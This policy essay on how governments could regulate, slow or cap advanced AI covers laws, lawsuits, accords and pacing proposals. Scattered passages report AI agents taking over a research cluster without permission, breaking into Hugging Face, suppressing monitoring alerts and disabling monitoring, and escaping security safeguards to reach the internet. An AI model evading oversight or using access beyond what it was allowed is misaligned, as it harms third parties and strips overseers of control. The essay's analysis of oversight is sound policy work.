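In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, so many people depend on it that change is slow and expensive. The dilemma is a reason to act early, but it also means that early rules are partly guesses.

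Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 came too early. Parliament wrote it for heavy steam engines, which damaged roads and frightened horses. It limited them to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. The low speed limits also applied to light petrol cars when they appeared, until Parliament exempted them in 1896. An AI law can go out of date much faster. One written in early 2023 to control what chatbots tell people might not have covered agents that break into other companies' computers.

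Regulation of thalidomide came too late in much of the world. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe physical abnormalities, as Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) recount in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*. The United States largely escaped because a 1938 law required companies to show that new drugs were safe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for more evidence and never approved the drug.

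Congress reacted to the thalidomide disaster in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with the disaster, since thalidomide did work as a sedative. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, although the number had already begun to fall. Even if legislators wait for a disaster before acting, they may then rush and write a poorly aimed law.

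The 1938 law also suggests a way around the dilemma. Nobody who wrote it had heard of thalidomide, but it worked because it let officials demand evidence of safety, whatever the danger turned out to be. An AI law could give officials the same power over the most capable models, and expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it. It would be hard to decide how much evidence is enough, since nobody can yet prove that an advanced AI model is safe.

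### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest case against emergency restrictions in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They doubt that anyone can meaningfully estimate the odds of extinction. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and while people kept control.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing useful products, and spreading those products through the economy. Each stage has its own limits on speed. A model can pass a law exam long before a developer can make it reliable enough for a law firm, and the firm then has to change how it works. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings around them. In dangerous uses, such as medicine, safety rules slow adoption further.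 Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades too, however quickly the models improve.

They also distinguish intelligence from power. A very capable system is dangerous only if it can act on the world, and people can limit that by giving it no more access than it needs, monitoring it and building in ways to shut it off. They expect much of human work to become supervising AI. They don't think a badly misaligned AI would get control of anything important, because it would first have to work reliably in less important jobs, where people would notice its failures.

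This leads them to prefer resilience, the ability of a society to withstand harm and recover, over what they call nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands. Licences and bans on open models are examples of nonproliferation. Narayanan and Kapoor make three main arguments against it:

- It gets harder to enforce as training a model of a given ability becomes cheaper.
- It makes society depend on a few companies, so one failure or leak could affect everyone.
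- It often acts in the wrong place. A model asked to write a marketing email can't tell whether the user will send it to customers or use it to steal passwords, but an email filter can catch the theft attempt.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to strengthen the systems that an attacker has to get through. Software makers can use AI to find their own flaws before criminals do, and laboratories that sell DNA can screen their orders. Governments can hire technical experts, require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and pay for research that reduces uncertainty about the risks. Most of these measures would be useful even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that AI is a normal technology.

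### How their predictions have fared

In late 2026, AI still seems to be spreading slowly through the economy as a whole. American unemployment is 4%, productivity is growing at about its long-run average, and clinicians in Kenya fully followed only a fifth of an AI tool's urgent warnings. AI is also much less useful for work that isn't done on a computer. The Stanford report found that robots succeeded at just 12% of real-world tasks, according to Caixin Global.

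AI has spread much faster in some places, especially at AI companies, where staff have the newest models and few outside rules. Criminals also adopt it without waiting for a safety review. Hiring of young people in office jobs exposed to AI has fallen within a few years, faster than the history of electric motors would suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that AI would be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has since beaten world-champion debaters at changing opinions, although that is an easier task.

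How quickly people adopt AI matters less for loss of control, which could begin inside an AI company before anyone else adopts the model. In the July attack, OpenAI's agents took control of a research cluster without anyone's permission, which counts against the idea that AI will have to earn people's trust before it gets power.

But the attack also supports the remedies in *AI as Normal Technology*, since tighter access controls and better monitoring might well have stopped it. The essay argues convincingly that governments should strengthen defenses whatever else they do. Its case that defenses are enough is weaker, because a society cannot recover from harm that leaves it unable to respond.

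### Preparing for a crisis nobody can predict

Governments can also prepare for an emergency without knowing which one is coming. From 2008 to 2020, pandemic influenza topped Britain's official list of risks, but the country's plans didn't anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) worry that governments are making the same mistake with AI by preparing for a few dangers they think are likely. Britain's security assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any it expects less than once in 100,000 years.

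They propose starting with the abilities a government would need in a crisis. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to computers rented from a cloud company. Who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let it order the company to shut the computers down? Planners would ask such questions about a wide range of crises, including engineered diseases, cyberattacks, loss of control and seizures of power, and then identify the abilities that helped in most of them.

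In a small trial, researchers rated 13 of 65 possible government abilities. Getting institutions moving and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities. Most abilities would not be ready in time without preparation. Responding to some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13, with no substitute for any of them, so a single gap could ruin the response. At most two of the researchers rated each ability, and they don't put much weight on the exact results.

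Still, a government could name the agency in charge and rehearse a shutdown with little downside. The power to order a shutdown needs more care, because a leader who could switch off any company's computers might use that ability against opponents. Congress could require a court to review every shutdown order within days.

### Does regulation reduce innovation?

Trump says he won't stifle AI's growth, and there is good evidence that regulation can reduce innovation. French companies face many extra labor rules once they have 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found that companies just below that size were less likely to respond to new business opportunities with new inventions. They estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the French economy by about 5%, with most of the loss in small improvements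 rather than radical inventions. An AI law that exempts small developers could have a similar effect on developers approaching the exemption's limit.

European privacy law seems to have done more damage. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examines 4.1 million apps on Google's app store. About a third of the apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. The study doesn't measure how much the added privacy was worth.

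Eguiluz and colleagues argue that regulation and innovation are compatible. With clear rules, companies know what they may build, and customers are more willing to use products they trust. The European Union's AI Act also provides for "sandboxes", in which developers can test products under a regulator's supervision and avoid fines if they follow an agreed plan.

Their main historical example is aviation. In 1959, a passenger in the United States or Canada had about a 1-in-25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each flight, compared with about 1 in 29 million in the United States and the EU now. Flying also became far more popular as it became safer. They credit regulation, but engines, radar and navigation also improved greatly, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from rules. Aviation regulators also learned from hundreds of crashes, which wouldn't be possible with a disaster that nobody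 survived.

The example shows that a heavily regulated industry can thrive, but it doesn't show that the rules do no harm. A moratorium is meant to prevent some inventions, and some of those might have saved lives.

Regulation can also change what people invent. David Popp's *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003) examines American rules on sulfur dioxide from coal power plants. New plants once had to install scrubbers that removed a fixed share of the pollution, and inventors responded by making scrubbers cheaper but no more effective. After 1990 each plant needed a permit for every ton it emitted and could sell the permits it didn't use, so inventors began making scrubbers that removed more. An AI law could similarly reward safety research by letting developers train more capable models once they had shown they could control them. A ban with no way to earn an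 exception would give developers much less reason to do that research.

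## How quickly have governments acted so far?

The main AI laws have taken between four months and more than seven years to go from proposal to application. The figure after each date in the table is the rough time horizon of the best public models at that point, based on METR's estimates.

| Law | Proposed | Enacted | Main duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules for public chatbots | April 2023: 5 minutes | July 2023: 5 minutes | August 2023: 5 minutes |
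| California's SB 53 | January 2025: 40 minutes | September 2025: a few hours | January 2026: 5 hours or more |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Mid-2024: 10–20 minutes | December 2024: 40 minutes | January 2026: 5 hours or more |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025: 1 hour | December 2025: 5 hours or more | January 2027: at least 27 hours |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Not in the 2021 proposal | Mid-2024: 10–20 minutes | August 2025: a few hours |
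| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021: seconds | Mid-2024: 10–20 minutes | December 2027 and August 2028: unknown |

California took a year, which is quick for a legislature but long enough, at the current pace, for time horizons to grow about tenfold.

### Europe's long wait

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. The Commission sorted AI systems by use, and wanted to ban a few uses and regulate "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. A model like GPT-4 has no single use, so the European Parliament and national governments added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. That chapter has applied since August 2025, but regulators couldn't fine the models' developers until August 2026.

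The high-risk rules have taken longer because companies were supposed to follow technical standards that didn't exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another in August. In mid-2026 the EU therefore postponed the rules for uses such as hiring by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028. By October the standards bodies had published only one of the standards.

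Legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU only gained time by postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, because the rules are still too demanding. Someone turned down for a job by faulty software might instead object to the delay. The postponement has little to do with extinction risk, since the EU didn't delay the rules for frontier models.

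Europe can act faster when a rule is narrow and popular. The same amendment banned AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Those bans took effect on 2 December 2026, about six months after legislators adopted them.

The attack on Hugging Face was an early test of the frontier rules. The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' break-ins, but legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). One difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models that companies have put on the European market, and OpenAI's agents ran on experimental models.

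### What the American states passed

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety procedures, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The state could pass it quickly because much of the work was already done. Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. In June 2025 they recommended disclosure, in July legislators added the main disclosure duties to SB 53, and in September Newsom signed it.

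The law already doesn't quite match what AI can do. Developers must report a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured, and nobody was hurt in July's attack. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, unless it does so in a test designed to provoke that behavior. OpenAI's lawyers could probably argue either way about whether this second rule applies to the company's agents.

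New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature passed it in three months, but Governor Kathy Hochul then spent six months negotiating changes, and developers got another year to prepare.

Colorado acted faster than either of those states. Legislators introduced a bill against discrimination by AI in April 2024, and Governor Jared Polis signed it five weeks later but asked them to fix it before it took effect. They postponed it in 2025. In May 2026, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people about AI, so the original never applied to anyone.

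### Washington tries to stop the states

The federal government has worked harder to override state AI laws than to write its own. In December 2025, Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws.

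None of these moves is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state law. That is mostly right, because Congress has to pass any federal law that overrides a state's. But threats can work without a court victory. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's act, and the state rewrote it before any judge ruled. Legislators there already had doubts about it, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason.

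Congress has come closer to a bargain in which developers accept federal duties and states lose some of their power. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would have required twice-yearly audits of the largest developers and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

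The pair's FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of the California and New York laws. On 19 November, after the midterms, Trahan called instead for a federal "floor" that would let states keep stronger rules. Democrats take over the House in January, which makes her version more likely to pass there. Somebody would still have to decide which laws count as stronger. A state that requires more paperwork but fewer tests, for example, could end up in court for years.

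### South Korea, China and Britain

South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into its AI Basic Act and passed it in December 2024, less than two weeks after impeaching the president for declaring martial law. A law with broad support can evidently pass even during a political crisis. The act took effect in January 2026, but the government promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year, and the largest fine is only about $20,000.

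China's regulators needed no legislature to approve their chatbot rules, and companies had little hope of overturning them in court. The regulators did respond to comments on the draft, for example by softening a demand that developers guarantee the accuracy of their training data. But the final rules still require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Governments can act very quickly when nobody can stop them, but that is a bad model for protecting democracy from AI.

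Britain moved quickly by building expertise instead of passing a law. In 2018 a House of Lords committee thought that talk of superintelligent machines distracted from more "mundane" risks, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). But within a year of ChatGPT's release, the government had founded the institute now known as AISI and hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The institute has since produced some of the best evidence about AI's hacking abilities. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but hadn't delivered them when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025. At that point the institute still depended on companies' cooperation, which a company with something to hide could have refused.

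### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed that frontier developers should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they follow instructions, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
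2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

This is a sensible design, similar to one banks use, except that bank regulators can punish a bank that ignores its auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, Basu reports.

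It is hard to tell what the accord has changed. Several of the practices were already in place at the six companies (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, and Trump said he was considering a ten-person safety committee. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first two layers are meant to catch such problems, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this one. But it had been investigating its agents since July, so it might well have published the problem without the accord. METR's October assessment of Anthropic isn't an example of the third layer, because METR was studying how fast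 AI research was speeding up, not whether Anthropic's safety controls worked.

### Suing under laws that already exist

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. They object to five practices:

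- making AI that improves itself
- developing superintelligence or AI that matches human intelligence
- releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks
- releasing systems that hack other people's computers
- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control

They also say the companies are creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that the whole community shares.

Much of the nonprofits' evidence comes from the companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites a warning in Anthropic's stock-offering documents that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This is a clever approach because Anthropic can't easily tell a judge that the danger is imaginary.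 These statements also help explain why the nonprofits want an order now instead of damages later.

The suit still faces serious obstacles. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that an unfair practice cost them money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this argument may succeed.

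The nonprofits will find it harder to show that the companies are breaking the law. A practice is "unlawful" only if it violates some other law. Hacking does, but hacking laws usually apply to people who knew what they were doing, and the companies say they didn't. No law forbids building superintelligence, so the nonprofits have to argue that building it is "unfair", which is a vaguer term. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted in September that anyone could sue over an AI catastrophe before it happened. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence that AI evades safety controls credible but calls the claims of existential risk speculative.

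Finally, a judge may not want to set national technology policy. California courts can refuse unfair competition cases that would require them to do so. Appeals could take years, and even a complete victory would bind only the companies in the suit.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has a better chance with the suit he filed against OpenAI four days later. He relies on the same two areas of law, but he doesn't have to show that he lost money, and he is suing over an attack that has already happened. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. His reason is that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. He also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's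 *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major lab has found.

Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

OpenAI would hardly notice that penalty. A court could count every misled customer instead, which would make the penalty much larger, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money.

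US states have also gone to court. Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The timing alone doesn't show that the request caused the pause, and the judge hadn't ruled by mid-November. Eight states sued OpenAI in October. Another suit instead accuses four AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow down.

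Bonta went to court four months after the attack, much sooner than a legislature could have written a law about it, though resolving a case takes longer than filing one. The fastest restriction so far was the federal government's two-week ban on two Anthropic models in June, which needed neither a new law nor a judge's prior approval.

### Why legislatures are slow

Some of the delay comes from a lack of knowledge. Legislators have to regulate systems that even the developers don't fully understand, and have few experts of their own to ask. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) puts the budget of CAISI, the federal testing center, at about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs. Legislators therefore depend for information on the same companies that lobby them.

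Divided power also slows legislation. An American bill usually needs a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so a minority can often block it. An EU law needs the agreement of the Parliament and most national governments. Meanwhile the technology changes, and legislators have to reopen questions they had settled, as the EU did after ChatGPT appeared.

But slowness also stops bad laws, including ones that would prevent action on AI. In May 2025 the House passed a huge budget bill by one vote. It contained a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and at least one representative who voted for it, Marjorie Taylor Greene, later said she hadn't known the ban was in it. The Senate removed the ban six weeks later by 99 votes to 1. If the House had been able to make law by itself, SB 53 and the RAISE Act might never have taken effect.

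Delay also gives people time to find flaws in a law that will affect them. Colorado's act, which took five weeks, shows how flaws can be missed without that time, though some of its critics just didn't want to be regulated.

### Eighteen days in 2008

Congress can act very quickly in an emergency. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008. Five days later, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage investments from banks. The House rejected an expanded version on 29 September, and American stocks fell about 7% that day. The House then passed a revised bill, which President Bush signed on 3 October.

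Several things made this possible. Treasury staff had sketched an emergency plan in April, five months before they needed it. Stock prices made the danger obvious. The Treasury could begin spending almost at once, and the banks wanted the money.

Acting so quickly had drawbacks. Congress approved the money mainly to buy bad mortgage investments, but within two weeks the Treasury had decided to buy shares in banks instead, which the law's broad wording allowed. Homeowners got far less help than banks did. The Treasury eventually got back more from the banks than it had put in, and the entire program cost taxpayers about $31 billion, but many voters never forgave the politicians who had supported it. The two weeks Congress took to pass the law were useful, because it removed a provision in the Treasury's first draft that would have barred any court from reviewing the Treasury's decisions.

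The bank rescue is only a partial guide to how quickly governments might act on AI, because it gave an industry money. Restraining the same industry took much longer. Even though nearly everyone had seen the damage, Congress didn't pass its main reform of bank regulation until July 2010. Banks then had until July 2015, almost seven years after Lehman's collapse, to comply with the rule against trading for their own profit. A law restricting AI companies would have to overcome the same kind of resistance, possibly before any comparable disaster.

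### Kornbluh's plan for faster control

Karen Kornbluh, a former American ambassador to the OECD, has proposed a way for democracies to restrain AI companies faster. She thinks the usual method, in which Congress passes a vague law and an independent agency works out the details, was already too slow and too open to industry influence. That method has since weakened because the Supreme Court has let the president fire the heads of most independent agencies and told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law.

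She wants Congress to write the main duties into the law itself. Developers would have to report incidents, for example, and prove to independent testers that a model met safety standards. Technical and national security experts would set those standards by a fixed deadline (six months in Senator Mark Kelly's plan). A new agency with its own funding would enforce them. If the agency didn't, state attorneys general and citizens could sue, and developers would be liable for harm they should have foreseen.

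The enforcement part is a good answer to a president who opposes regulation, since he couldn't stop every state from going to court. But it would lead to inconsistent rulings and some weak lawsuits, which is another reason to exempt small developers.

Her best idea for speed is that default rules should take effect if the agency misses a deadline. Congress did this with hazardous waste in 1984. It told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards, and provided that companies couldn't bury the waste at all if the agency was late. Companies that would normally have lobbied for delay had a reason to want the standards on time. The agency issued the last major set on the day of the final deadline, in May 1990.

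Under Europe's AI Act, by contrast, the EU postponed the duties when the standards were late, so companies that disliked the rules had little reason to hurry. But a default for AI would be harder to choose than one for waste. A strict default could become a long ban that nobody had properly debated if the experts couldn't agree on a test, while a weak one would put no pressure on anyone. Congress could start with something in between, such as forbidding a developer to give its newest model internet access, even for internal use, until an outside tester had checked the safeguards.

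## What would the proposals to slow or ban advanced AI do, and could they be enforced?

Requiring an outsider to check a new model's safeguards before it goes online would still leave its developer free to build it. Several proposals from 2026 go further: Amodei wants to limit how fast AI can improve itself, Altman wants to limit how far it can surpass people, and Sanders wants to freeze data-center construction and permanently ban superintelligence. Each proposal needs a clear trigger, an enforcer and a penalty large enough to matter to a very rich company, and each has a loophole.

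### Testing before release

Amodei's June proposal is the mildest. A developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would need an outside organization to test it for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the model's release only over those dangers, so that a president couldn't use the power to punish a company he disliked. Fines would depend on a developer's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, Quartz (2026) reports. They would hurt a large company far more than the $2,500 per violation in Bonta's suit.

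OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. Under that plan, evaluators could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out, and most of the institutions it relies on don't exist yet. Amodei's plan also relies mostly on institutions that don't exist yet. Third Way considers CAISI's budget, which it puts at $15 million, a little above Kornbluh's figure, too small for CAISI to assess models systematically.

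The weakest part is the trigger, which is a threshold of computing power. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that a system's abilities increasingly come from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. A model could therefore pass its tests and become dangerous later, if someone connects it to better tools. Testing before release would also have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which involved models OpenAI was still testing.

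Amodei's November outline covers only companies at or near the frontier, which would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Testers could block training as well as release, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, an investor's newsletter.

### Evaluators with office badges

A regulator can't stop dangerous training it doesn't know about, so in September Amodei proposed that every frontier company host embedded evaluators. They would have desks, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and help judge whether its training methods were producing AI that behaves as intended.

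Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Parekh writes that Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also endorsed Amodei's essay within hours, but that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips AI companies use, disagreed. By November, Amodei had reported that evaluators were at work at Anthropic. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will bring in evaluators from several organizations. It also published figures on how much of its research AI does, how well staff oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power.

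So far the arrangement is voluntary, and a company that ended it would face only bad publicity. A company can also let evaluators see everything and then stop them from telling anyone, much as Anthropic redacted METR's October report. A law should give evaluators the right to take their findings to a regulator without the company's permission.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of activities. AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters training data, which is fairly harmless. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor with no human involved, and that successor could do the same. Amodei thinks this could soon be possible and that no company should do it.

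He proposes a waiting period to separate the two. After training a model with "significantly greater capabilities", a company could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Evaluators would have time to look for dangerous behavior before it could spread to later models.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) calls hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Häggström supposes that Anthropic is six generations of models away from permanently losing control. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days, or less than three months.

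On the same assumption, the legal version would add 360 to 540 days, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. But both totals are too high because they assume that all progress stops during each wait, when researchers would carry on with the previous model. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a model 14 days behind the newest has a time horizon about 8% shorter, which would hardly slow researchers down. A model 90 days behind has a time horizon 43% shorter, which would slow them considerably. R&D World (2026) cites a median gap of 49 days between a leading lab's frontier releases early in 2026, so a lab that had to wait 90 days might still be working with the model before last.

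A company could get around the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count as "significantly" better, or by relabeling its work. Anthropic lets its safety and security teams use a new model during the wait, which is sensible, but an engineer who uses it to make training software more secure might also make training faster. Evaluators would have to read the records of what staff asked the model to do, so the speed limit would depend on having them inside the company.

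Under Amodei's last, broader principle, the government would block companies from training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He wants states to be free to set stricter rules in most areas, and says obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points but doubts that careful management can make superintelligence safe.

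### What the companies have done so far

Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next models from November to at least January and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. OpenAI's delay in September happened because an internal model had got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

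Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors don't seem to have minded, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. The company can end these measures whenever it likes. The day before his essay appeared, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models.

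Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do. This is hard to fault as a moral principle, but it is less clear how much it would achieve. In Gan's model of three labs, one lab slowing down alone reduced the risk of catastrophe far less than all three slowing down together. A company that stopped would also give up its influence over the others. On the other hand, essays have not persuaded governments to act, and a leading developer closing its frontier research out of fear might.

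### A cap on how smart AI may become

On the day of Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI companies would agree on a limit and cross it only after showing that their safeguards were good enough for the next level. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The proposal is therefore also relevant to gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every AI obeyed its owner.

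A limit needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (pretraining). If p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, then:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

If a model gives two successive words in a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is the square root of 2 × 8, or 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on intelligence would forbid models with perplexity below a certain number.

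This improves on counting computing power because it also captures gains in efficiency. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a METR staff member says such gains appear to be a large part of the recent acceleration.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models attempt tasks and software rewards success. That stage teaches models skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code, so a cap on perplexity could push companies to do more of it. A company might also game the measure by excluding the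 kind of text that appears in the test from its training data, which would make its model look weaker than it is.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among downloadable models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of abilities rose 52% as fast as they did among the best downloadable models. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a cap (12 ÷ 0.52), with a 95% confidence interval of 16 to 34 months. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because companies would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't cover.

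Even a weak limit on AI progress would be useful, since 11 extra months is close to what Amodei hopes to gain. But under OpenAI's proposal, the companies would enforce the limit themselves, with no legal penalty, so Karpf's objection to letting the industry police itself fully applies. It would be safer to combine perplexity with tests of finished models and Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does.

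### Freezing the data centers

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would bar companies from starting or finishing construction of certain data centers, or upgrading existing ones, as soon as it became law. It covers any site used to develop or run AI "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power per server rack.

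The Secretary of Energy could inspect sites, demand documents and withhold future permits from companies that didn't comply. The bill contains no fines or prison terms. It bans exports of chips for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws, which now probably means every country. The export ban would make it harder for companies to escape the freeze by building abroad, but would also cut off close allies and give them a reason to buy Chinese chips.

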